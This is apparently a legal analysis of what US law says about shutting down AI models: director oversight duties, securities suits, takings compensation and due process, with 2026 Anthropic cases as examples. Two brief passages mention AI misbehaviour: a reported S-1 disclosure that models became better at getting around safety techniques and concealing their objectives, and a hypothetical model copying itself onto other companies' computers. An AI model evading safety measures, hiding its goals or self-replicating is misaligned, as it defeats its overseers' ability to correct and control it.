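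Boeing's experience suggests that the board of an AI developer should receive regular reports on dangerous capabilities and security incidents, and that employees should be able to reach the board without going through the chief executive. If someone proposes withdrawing a model, the board should discuss the proposal and record the reasons for its decision. The shareholders in the first Boeing case obtained more than 44,100 company documents before they sued. Where those documents showed no discussion of safety, Zurn inferred that there had been none. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, but they can still ask for board minutes.

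The two cases also suggest that a *Caremark* claim over an AI model would often be harder to win than one over an airplane. Zurn distinguished legal risk, the risk that a company is breaking the law, from the business risk that comes with its line of work. Boards have wide discretion over business risk. In a 2022 decision that she cited, a Delaware court found no case in which directors had been held liable for failing to monitor business risk alone. Aviation and food companies have to follow detailed safety rules, but few American laws specify how safe an AI model must be. The directors of an AI developer could argue that misuse of its model is a business risk.

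That argument gets weaker as legislatures pass AI safety laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer committed in its framework to withdraw any model that crossed a danger threshold, and the directors learned that a model had crossed it and did nothing, shareholders could accuse them of knowingly letting the company break the law. The warning must also match the eventual harm. A report that criminals were using a model to write scam emails would not count as a warning that it could help make a pathogen.

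Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm had defended Boeing's directors, also concluded from the second case that conscientious board oversight matters (*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). The directors of an AI developer can therefore protect themselves either by withdrawing a dangerous model or by examining the evidence carefully and keeping it on sale. Their legal risk is greatest if they avoid finding out whether the model is dangerous. The chance of a derivative suit gives them a strong reason to ask about safety, but only a weak reason to shut the model down.

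### When the company misled investors

Investors often file a securities suit soon after a share price drops, but the drop does not prove that anybody misled them. They usually sue under one of two federal provisions: Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in buying and selling securities, or Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false statements in a registration statement.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
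|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold shares while a false statement distorted the price | People who bought shares issued under the registration statement |
| Which statements count | Any material statement to the market | Material errors and omissions in the registration statement |
| State of mind | The speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing a reasonable investigation |
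| Link to the loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | The defendant must prove that something else caused it |

In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why a fall in the share price is not enough. Investors said they had overpaid for Dura's shares because the company had misled them about an asthma device's prospects. The Court held that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss, since the buyer could resell at the same price. The investor must show that the truth came out and caused the loss, because shares can also fall after changed expectations, new competition or bad news that nobody had hidden.

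In a hypothetical case, an investor buys shares in an AI developer at $100. In May, the developer discovers a danger in its main model. It withdraws the model the next day and explains why, and the shares fall to $70. The investor has lost $30 a share but has no securities claim, because everything the company said was true when it said it.

The result changes if the developer found the danger in January but told investors in February that its tests had found no serious problems. Someone who bought in March would argue that the hidden danger caused the whole $30 fall. The developer might answer that part of the fall had another cause, such as a rival's new product. It would also try to show that whoever wrote the February statement had not heard about the January tests.

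Uncertain evidence can still be important enough to disclose. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received reports that some users of its cold remedy lost their sense of smell. It argued that it did not need to tell investors because the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as a general requirement, since doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. An AI developer likewise could not assume that investors would ignore a handful of alarming test results. But Rule 10b-5 does not require a company to disclose everything it knows, so withholding the results would be a problem mainly if it made the developer's other statements misleading.

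Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller with sales of about $2.5 billion a year, is a good test of what investors sue over. Merck voluntarily withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in long-term users. Merck's shares fell about 27% that day.

Investors had filed the first securities suit almost eleven months earlier, in November 2003. They objected to what Merck had said about a trial, published in 2000, in which patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck had said that naproxen probably protected the heart, but the investors claimed that Merck did not truly believe this. They did not claim that Merck was wrong to withdraw the drug. The withdrawal mattered to their case mainly because it revealed the danger and caused much of their loss.

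Merck argued that the investors had sued too late, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2010. In 2016 Merck agreed to pay investors $830 million, plus up to $232 million for their legal fees and expenses, without admitting fault. Shareholders also brought derivative suits accusing Merck's directors of ignoring warnings about the drug.

The Vioxx case suggests that investors are unlikely to win damages from an AI developer that has been honest with them merely because it withdrew a popular model. If a developer has already misled investors, withdrawing the model could expose the falsehood and prompt a suit. But waiting would usually make the eventual claim larger, because more people would buy shares at an inflated price each month.

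Developers also make many more public statements about safety than most companies do, including test results, safety policies and assessments of how dangerous each model is. Courts usually treat a claim such as "safety is our priority" as too general to mislead anyone. But a claim such as "we tested this model and found that it gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" is specific enough to support a suit if the company knew it was false.

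Boeing faced both kinds of suit after the panel blew off the 737 MAX. In 2024 a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss the shareholders' securities class action. Two years later Zurn dismissed the derivative suit, explaining that the federal claims were about what Boeing had told investors about its safety oversight, whereas the case before her was about the oversight itself. Likewise, an AI developer's directors could supervise safety well enough to defeat a *Caremark* claim, and the company could still be sued for exaggerating how well they had done so.

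### What Anthropic told investors about its risks

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the company's business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions without human intervention, and that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

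These warnings would help Anthropic if it had to withdraw a model because of a danger it discovered after the listing. An investor could not plausibly claim to have believed the models were free of such risks. Courts also judge a registration statement by the facts at the time it took effect, so a danger that nobody had found by November 2026 would not make the document false.

A warning protects a company much less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In a 2023 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court let investors sue over a warning that outsiders could misuse people's data, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without a ruling. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by disclosing some risks as facts, such as that its models had become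 better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

Suppose, though, that when Anthropic sold its shares, it already had test results that would probably force it to withdraw a particular model. Investors would not have learned this from a general warning about catastrophe. Under Section 11, the company could be liable even if it had left the results out of its registration statement by mistake. Its best protection would be to state specifically that it might withdraw a profitable model for safety reasons, even on uncertain evidence, and that its revenue could fall sharply as a result.

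Damages under Section 11 also cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares, and an investor's loss is measured from no higher than that price. If the offering price was $50 and an investor later paid $70, a fall to $35 would allow a claim of at most $15 a share, not $35. If the shares were still worth more than $50 when the investor sued, the investor could recover nothing. Once other shares enter the market, investors may also struggle to prove that theirs came from the offering.

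Anthropic also warned investors that its dispute with the US government could seriously harm its reputation and make customers delay or cancel purchases. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. A federal court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

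An order that takes a model away from everyone does more damage than an agency's decision to stop buying from Anthropic. But the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was front-page news five months before the listing, so a share buyer would struggle to claim that another government order came as a surprise. The buyer would have a better case if officials had privately threatened a new order before the share sale and Anthropic had told investors that the matter was closed.

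Shareholders who dislike a shutdown will have few options besides suing or selling their shares. Anthropic warned that its governance structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. No shareholder suit over the listing appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none will come, because investors generally have a year after discovering a false statement to sue under Section 11, with an outer limit of three years after the offering.

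## Must the US government pay when it orders a model offline?

A developer that loses revenue because of a government order could try to recover it from the government under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. The clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. It plainly applies when the government seizes a farmer's land to build a road. It can also apply to a *regulatory taking*, in which the owner keeps the property but a regulation burdens it so heavily that the government must pay compensation.

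A developer would very probably get no compensation for a suspension of a few weeks. Its claim would be stronger if the ban were permanent, but would probably still fail. Its strongest claim would be over an order to delete the model. Proof that the model was dangerous could defeat all three claims.

### What property does an order affect?

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that only trade secret law is likely to protect them. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical process. Patents cover specific inventions, whereas AI progress comes mostly from better data, more computing power and know-how.

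In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because other people don't have it, so its owner loses the property once others can use it.

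This reasoning would help a developer fight an order to publish its weights, but a shutdown leaves them secret. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) analyzes a case that is also about disclosure. In a shutdown case, the developer would have to argue that the government took its right to use the weights. *Monsanto* gives that argument some support, because the opinion quotes an earlier definition of property as the right "to possess, use and dispose of" a thing.

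Some scholars think trade secrets should not have this constitutional protection. Kapczynski criticizes how companies now use the Takings Clause to fight disclosure rules, when trade secret law was once about fair competition. But the Supreme Court still cites *Monsanto* favorably, according to Musser, so a developer could probably establish that its weights are property.

The developer's contracts are also property, but it is harder to show that a shutdown takes them. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Omnia's contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output and told it not to fulfill the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. The Court reasoned that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things" and held that the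 government had ended the contract without taking it.

In 2008, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for money against the federal government, applied *Omnia* to the loss of an entire line of business. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress replaced private airport screeners with federal ones, and a screening company called Huntleigh lost its airline contracts. The court refused to compensate Huntleigh even though the government had taken over its work. A developer's claim for lost customers would be weaker, because a government that shuts down a model does not start serving those customers itself.

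A developer is unlikely to win compensation for its hardware, because it keeps its chips and can run other models on them. The government would have to pay if it took over the data center.

### When does an order become a taking?

A physical taking, in which the government seizes or occupies property, is the easiest kind to prove. The government must then pay, however good its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47% in one year, to keep prices stable. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking, but acknowledged that the government could have prohibited the sale of the same raisins without physically taking them.

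An order to stop selling access to a model resembles the sales ban, while an order to give the government a copy of the weights is closer to the raisin case. Seizing part of the company would be an even clearer taking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the senator's proposal to seize half the stock of major AI companies would be a taking, and that the government should restrict dangerous uses of AI instead.

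An order to delete the weights is harder to classify, because the developer would lose them without the government acquiring them. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's ban on possessing devices that make guns fire faster. It found no physical taking because owners did not have to hand the devices to the state or to anyone else. A developer could cite an 1871 case in which the Supreme Court held that flooding a man's land with a dam was a taking, even though he still owned the land.

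A second rule covers regulations that leave property with no economic value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned him from building houses there. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. But it added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

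Judges disagree about whether the *Lucas* rule on total loss of value applies beyond land. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. Musser points out that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure would wipe out a trade secret's value, and the other thought the *Lucas* rule applied only to land but still found a taking.

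A 19-day suspension would not count as a total loss in any case. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not a total loss, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. A developer could argue that models lose value much faster than land. By November 2026 Anthropic was already selling a successor to Fable 5, so a 32-month suspension could have cost the company nearly everything the model was worth. That argument might work for a suspension of a year or two, but not for one of 19 days.

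Whether the government must pay for a permanent ban depends largely on what the court counts as the property. A ban might wipe out the value of one model but only a tenth of the value of the developer's business. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court treated two adjoining lots as one property, partly because a reasonable owner would have expected that. A developer that builds several models from the same data and code would find it hard to argue that one of them is a separate property. It may also be able to keep using the banned model internally, for example to train its next one.

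### The three *Penn Central* factors

Courts judge most claims that fail these two tests under a third, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the Supreme Court found no taking. Courts now consider a regulation's economic impact, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. These factors have no fixed weights, so results are hard to predict.

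| | 19-day suspension | Permanent ban on serving the model | Order to delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | About 5% of a year's revenue from the model | Everything except the value of internal use | The whole value of the weights |
| Expectations | Little reason to expect uninterrupted sales | Depends on the law when the developer released the model | Better, because such orders are rare |
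| Character of the action | Temporary restriction | Permanent restriction on use | Closest to a seizure |
| Likely result | No taking | Probably no taking | Uncertain |

Owners can lose a great deal without receiving compensation. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court accepted that a landowner whose property lost 95% of its value might get nothing. A case involving the egg producer Rose Acre Farms is closer to a safety suspension of an AI model. In the early 1990s, the government stopped the company from selling fresh eggs from farms linked to salmonella, although the company could still sell them for pasteurizing at a lower price. A trial court awarded the company about $5.4 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed the award in 2009, finding that the losses were not severe enough and that the government was protecting public health.

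The *Monsanto* case shows that expectations depend heavily on what the government has promised. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA would keep trade secrets confidential, so Monsanto could reasonably expect confidentiality for data it submitted in those years. It could not expect this for later data, because a new law specified how the agency might use them. It also could not expect it for earlier data, because the government had promised nothing and Monsanto worked in an industry that had long been "the focus of great public concern and significant government regulation".

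Nobody in government appears to have promised Anthropic that Fable 5 could stay on sale. Federal testers examined its safeguards before release, but testing a product does not permanently approve it. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The government could cite this to show that the company expected such orders. Anthropic would point to the rest of the sentence, which called for a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

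Developers' expectations are probably weaker now than they were in June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" federal licensing system for AI models, based on a framework the administration had not published by mid-October. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of both parties have introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. If the bill passed, a developer that released a model afterwards would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. The developer could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that acquiring property after a restriction takes effect does not automatically defeat a claim.

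The character of the action favors the government if the order applies to every model with the same dangerous ability, but less so if it singles out one company while competitors keep selling equally capable models. The Supreme Court said in 1960 that the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". However, the Court has allowed some very uneven burdens. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to more urgent work. The mines posed no danger to the public, but in 1958 the Court held that the government owed their owners nothing.

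### Stopping a dangerous use

The government's best defense is that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers others. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when the state banned beer. The Supreme Court held that banning a use that lawmakers consider harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) extended this to destroying property. Virginia ordered a landowner to cut down red cedars because they hosted a fungus that damaged nearby apple trees. The owner had done nothing wrong, but the Court held that the state could destroy the cedars without paying for them in order to save the more valuable orchards. The government could similarly argue that a developer must delete its weights because of what other people would do with them.

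The Federal Circuit accepted a similar argument about nuclear technology in 1988. Allied-General had spent more than $200 million on a plant to reprocess nuclear fuel when the government stopped the project because reprocessing could help spread nuclear weapons. The court refused compensation, reasoning that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The decision is bad for AI developers because Allied-General lost even though the government had encouraged its investment and the danger came largely from what others might do with the technology.

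The *Lucas* decision limits this defense when property loses all its value. The government must then show that existing law would already have prohibited the use, and a legislature's declaration that the use is harmful is not enough. If a model gave criminals working instructions for a pathogen, a court might well find that running the model was a public nuisance. The case for suspending Fable 5 was much weaker because, according to Anthropic, the software flaws in the demonstration behind the order were minor and already known.

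### Destroying property in an emergency

The government can sometimes destroy property without paying for it when an emergency leaves no time for alternatives. In December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It later paid for the fuel and vehicles, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay for the terminals. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should pay for property destroyed to help win a war.

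This defense would fit an order to delete a model that was copying itself onto other companies' computers. The government would find it harder to use if officials had debated the danger for three months, or if the developer could have locked the weights away instead of deleting them. Musser suggests that courts might extend the emergency and public-health exceptions to some AI disclosure rules. Those exceptions would fit an emergency shutdown more naturally.

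### Trade restrictions and revocable permission

A business that depends on the government's permission has little claim to compensation if the government withdraws that permission. In 1989, the government suspended and then revoked Mitchell Arms's federal permits to import semiautomatic rifles. The Federal Circuit held in 1993 that the company had no property right to import the rifles and sell them in the United States, because its ability to do so had depended entirely on the permits. The same court had earlier rejected a claim by engineers who lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company because of US sanctions. It reasoned that they should have foreseen the risk, since relations with Libya were already deteriorating when they signed their contracts.

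The June 2026 order was a trade restriction too, so the government would have a good defense against a claim for lost sales to foreigners. That defense would be weaker for sales to Americans, because Anthropic had never needed a permit to sell Fable 5 in the United States.

But the government could also argue that its order did not prohibit those sales. A court might still hold the government responsible for losses from the first few days, because the government demanded immediate compliance, but blame later losses on the company's lack of nationality checks.

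### Bump stocks, Covid closures and evictions

Three sets of recent cases suggest how courts would apply these rules. The first is about bump stocks, attachments that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018, the federal government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. The Federal Circuit refused compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). It reasoned that federal law had banned new machine guns long before the owners bought their bump stocks, so they never had a right to keep a device that the government validly classified as a machine gun.

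In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns. This undermined the reasoning in *McCutchen*, although the Court did not say whether owners should be paid. The *McCutchen* argument would be hard to use against an AI developer anyway, because no federal statute banned dangerous models when today's models went on sale.

Businesses that had to close during the Covid-19 pandemic mostly lost their takings claims. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected one such claim because the governor's closure order was temporary and protected lives. Many pandemic closures lasted much longer than 19 days, and the businesses had not created the danger, so a developer whose own product caused the concern is unlikely to do better.

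Landlords were more successful. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions for unpaid rent, and the ban lasted nearly a year. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that landlords had a valid claim for a physical taking, because the order made them house people they had a right to remove. In June 2025, the court voted seven to three not to rehear the case, according to Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline. The dissenting judge in the 2024 decision had warned that the government could owe more than $50 billion.

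The landlords won because the government had forced them to let other people occupy their property. A model shutdown does the opposite by barring everyone from using the model. The equivalent of the CDC's order would be one requiring a developer to keep serving customers who had stopped paying. The landlords also chose not to argue that the order was a regulatory taking, the claim most developers would have to make.

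### Must the government pay when it bans an app?

The closest recent software case concerns TikTok. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban in the United States. TikTok argued that this would destroy the whole value of its American business. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected the claim because ByteDance could sell the app, or at least its code, brand and user base. TikTok also argued that a sale was impractical, partly because of Chinese export restrictions, but the court blamed China for that difficulty.

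In *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, Marien (2025) argues that the government would owe nothing even if a ban destroyed TikTok's entire value in the United States. Marien thinks the *Lucas* rule on total loss of value covers only land, so the *Penn Central* factors decide the case. A court should then ask whether the government has pursued similar aims before and whether the company should have expected this kind of measure. Governments have long restricted trade for national security, and a ban on a foreign app resembles an import ban.

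The loss of value would still count in TikTok's favor, but Marien argues that if the factors are evenly balanced, the expectations factor should decide the case. Otherwise the government might have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new drug. Marien would still require the government to name its specific security concern and explain how the ban addresses it.

An American AI developer's best reply is that its model is not an import. Before June 2026, the government had never taken a generally available model offline, so a domestic developer had less warning than a Chinese company had during years of tension with China. The tobacco case also shows that heavy regulation does not make every new measure foreseeable. Judges there accepted that governments had regulated cigarettes for decades, but still found that the companies could expect to keep their recipes secret. Marien's approach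 could become circular, because each ban without compensation makes the next one easier to foresee.

The TikTok ruling leaves room for this reply. TikTok argued only that it faced a total loss and did not rely on *Penn Central*, according to inversecondemnation (2024), a blog about takings law. The blog also expresses unease about requiring an owner to give up ownership to avoid a taking. An AI developer might not even be able to avoid a ban by selling. The 2024 law targeted TikTok's owner, so a sale would have solved the problem, but a ban on a dangerous model would also apply to any buyer.

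These arguments give a domestic developer a credible case against a permanent ban if the evidence of danger is weak. But if the model can help someone make a pathogen, Marien's comparison with banned drugs is hard to rebut.

### Where the developer would sue

Under the Tucker Act, takings claims for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims. A judge decides the case without a jury, and the losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit. The developer has six years to sue, so Anthropic could bring a claim over the June 2026 order until about June 2032.

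The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot cancel an order, so a developer that wants its model back online has to sue in a federal district court. By statute, the claims court cannot hear a case if the developer already has a suit pending elsewhere over essentially the same facts. A developer that challenges the order first might therefore have to wait for that case to end before claiming compensation, while the six-year deadline for filing that claim continues to run.

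In the claims court, the developer must treat the order as lawful, because the Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes rather than forbidding the taking. Arguments that the agency misread its powers or had no good reason to act are grounds for canceling the order, so they belong in the other court. The developer may therefore be in the awkward position of telling one judge that the order was illegal and later asking another to assume it was valid.

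The government tried to take advantage of this in *Darby*, arguing that it could not owe compensation for the CDC's eviction ban because the agency had no authority to impose it. The Supreme Court had indicated in 2021 that the CDC probably lacked that power. But the Federal Circuit held that even an unlawful action can be "authorized" for a takings claim if officials acted in good faith within their normal duties and Congress had not clearly prohibited it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, officials could occupy someone's property for months, fight every attempt to remove them, and then refuse to pay because they should never have been there.

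The dissenting judge objected that only Congress can commit public money, so an agency that exceeds its powers should not be able to create a large bill for taxpayers. But the majority's rule would help Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's normal duties include running export controls. Its order would probably count as authorized even if a court later found that using a model over the internet is not an export. Anthropic would still have to prove that the order took its property.

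### How a court would value the loss

Compensation is normally the property's market value when the government took it, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. It usually excludes the owner's other business losses. In 1925 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a family for the business they lost when the government took their farmland, although the government had paid them for the land.

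The Court was more generous when a taking was temporary. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and ran it for more than three years. In 1949 the Court held that the owner should receive a fair rent, plus compensation for any lasting damage to its customer base. The owner could not set up another laundry in the meantime, because it would get its old one back when the Army left. A developer could use the same argument if customers left during a suspension and never came back.

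Suppose a model brings in $2 billion a year after running costs, and a court decides that a 19-day suspension was a taking. The simplest estimate of fair rent would be 19 days of that income, or about $104 million. If the developer recovered half of the lost income from customers who switched to its other models, the figure would fall to about $52 million.

For a permanent ban, the court would estimate what a buyer would have paid for the model just before the order. If the model was likely to earn $2 billion in the next year and $500 million the year after before becoming obsolete, a buyer would have paid somewhat less than $2.5 billion, because the income would arrive later and might not arrive at all. The court would then subtract the model's remaining value for internal use. The developer's training costs would matter little, since a buyer pays for future income.

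If the government ordered the developer to delete the weights but let it train a similar model, the cost of retraining might limit the award. A developer that could rebuild the model for $300 million would struggle to claim $2 billion for the weights, though it could argue that it lost sales while rebuilding.

A model's danger would also reduce its market price. A buyer who knew that a model could help make a pathogen would expect lawsuits and new regulation, and might pay very little for it. The court should ignore any fall in value caused by the order, because otherwise the government could reduce its bill by announcing the ban in advance. In practice, it would be hard to separate this fall from the one caused by the danger, because buyers may first learn of the danger from the order.

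### Could customers claim?

Customers would almost certainly fail to get compensation from the government. Even if Legion LegalTech had a contractual right to use Fable 5, as it told the court, it was in much the same position as the steel buyer in *Omnia*. In both cases, the government stopped the supplier from performing the contract but did not take over the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court worried that if such buyers were entitled to compensation, the government would owe money on "an appalling number" of contracts that its wartime orders had made impossible to perform, and shutting down a widely used model could affect far more contracts.

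Anthropic's standard terms give many customers no right to service during a legal ban, so the government could not have taken such a right from them.

*Omnia* has an exception for cases in which the government takes the customer's place. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), the government took over a ship under construction for a company, along with the benefit of the company's payments, plans and low contract price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the company's rights under the contract. A similar case could arise with AI if the government took over computing capacity that a bank had reserved and paid for, and used it to run the model for the military. The bank could then have a claim, but a customer whose model only went offline would not.

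Customers might also have an argument if the government deliberately targeted their contracts. General Motors and Chrysler dropped many of their dealers during the 2009 bailout, and the dealers said the government had required this in return for its money. In 2014 the Federal Circuit let the dealers' claims continue because they alleged that the government had targeted their contracts specifically. But in 2019 it ruled against a group of the dealers because they had not proved that their dealerships would have been worth anything without the bailout.

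Foreign customers could say that the June directive targeted them in the same way, since its whole purpose was to stop them from using the models. But the government's trade defense is strongest against them. American customers would not face that defense, but the directive did not apply to them, so they could hardly claim that it targeted them.

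## What hearing and reasons does the government owe before or after an order?

A developer that gets no compensation for a shutdown order may still be able to demand an explanation and a chance to respond. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person or company of liberty or property "without due process of law". A *procedural due process* claim concerns how the government reached its decision, so a developer could win one even if its model was dangerous.

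### When a hearing has to come first

The developer first has to show that the order deprives it of liberty or property that the Constitution protects. Its strongest claims involve its trade secrets and its freedom to sell a lawful product inside the United States. Lost sales to foreigners are a weaker basis, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

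Courts then decide how much process the government owed. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man lost his disability benefits without a prior oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed how much he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake that extra safeguards would prevent, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. It ruled against him, partly because he could object in writing before the payments stopped and would get back pay if he won a later hearing.

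In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. When the warehouse refused, the city stopped all deliveries to and from it. The Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy dangerous food without a hearing first, because the owner could later sue for damages and prove the food had been sound.

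*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a model shutdown. A federal law required inspectors to stop a mining operation immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The operator could then ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure, noting that the law gave inspectors specific standards and operators a prompt review.

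### Notice in national-security cases

The government cannot avoid giving notice merely by citing national security. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a company owned by two Chinese nationals had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used. CFIUS, the committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments, told the company to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret.

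The government argued that Ralls accepted the risk when it bought the projects without asking for clearance. The court rejected that argument, and its ruling would help a developer that released a model without seeking permission the law did not require.

The same court applied *Ralls* in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", which excluded it from some government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) explained that the government can postpone notice only if it shows a specific need to do so, such as the risk in an earlier case that a yacht's owner could move or hide it before officials seized it. The Pentagon argued that companies with advance notice might conceal their ties to foreign governments, but it did not explain how Hesai,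 a publicly traded company already on the list, would have done so.

An agency could make a better case for postponing notice of a model shutdown, because criminals might rush to use the model if the public learned it would go offline the next day. But the agency could avoid that risk by warning only the developer, which could prepare its answer in confidence.

### Did the June 2026 order meet these standards?

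A court would probably have let the government suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 without a hearing if officials sincerely believed attackers could use the models right away. The government would have a harder time defending how little it explained. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the company still had not learned the government's reasons when the controls ended.

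Under *Mathews*, the risk of a mistake would count heavily in Anthropic's favor. If officials had shared the demonstration behind the order on June 12, the company could have tried to show them within days that other models could produce it too. Sending a short unclassified summary would have burdened the government very little.

The government would reply that Anthropic had a chance to respond, because its staff met officials in Washington and the two sides negotiated until the controls ended. Anthropic evidently understood the main concern, since it built a filter to address it. But a company that has to guess the accusation cannot answer it properly, and nothing public shows that the government ever put its case in writing. If it never did, that omission would have been hard to justify as an emergency measure by the second week.

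Customers would have a much weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for patients at a nursing home it considered substandard. The residents faced a move, but the Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. American customers who lost Fable 5 were in a similar position. The June order applied directly to foreign users, but those outside the United States generally cannot claim due process under the US Constitution.

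### How far can courts review an export control order?

The exact legal basis of the June order is not public. According to Mishcon de Reya, the order cited national security authorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally imposes license requirements under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the order probably rested on that law.

The Export Control Reform Act removes most of the usual grounds for a lawsuit. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, so Anthropic could not have won just by showing that the Commerce Department misjudged Fable 5.

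A developer can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers, but it has to show an extreme error. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor, argued that the Act did not allow a listing for human rights reasons. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing, because the department had not clearly violated a specific command in the statute.

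Legion LegalTech would have faced the same difficulty with its June argument that the government had exceeded its export control powers. The doubt over whether using a model online counts as an export would help the challenger in an ordinary APA case, where the judge decides what the statute means, but it helps the government in an *ultra vires* case, where the error has to be obvious.

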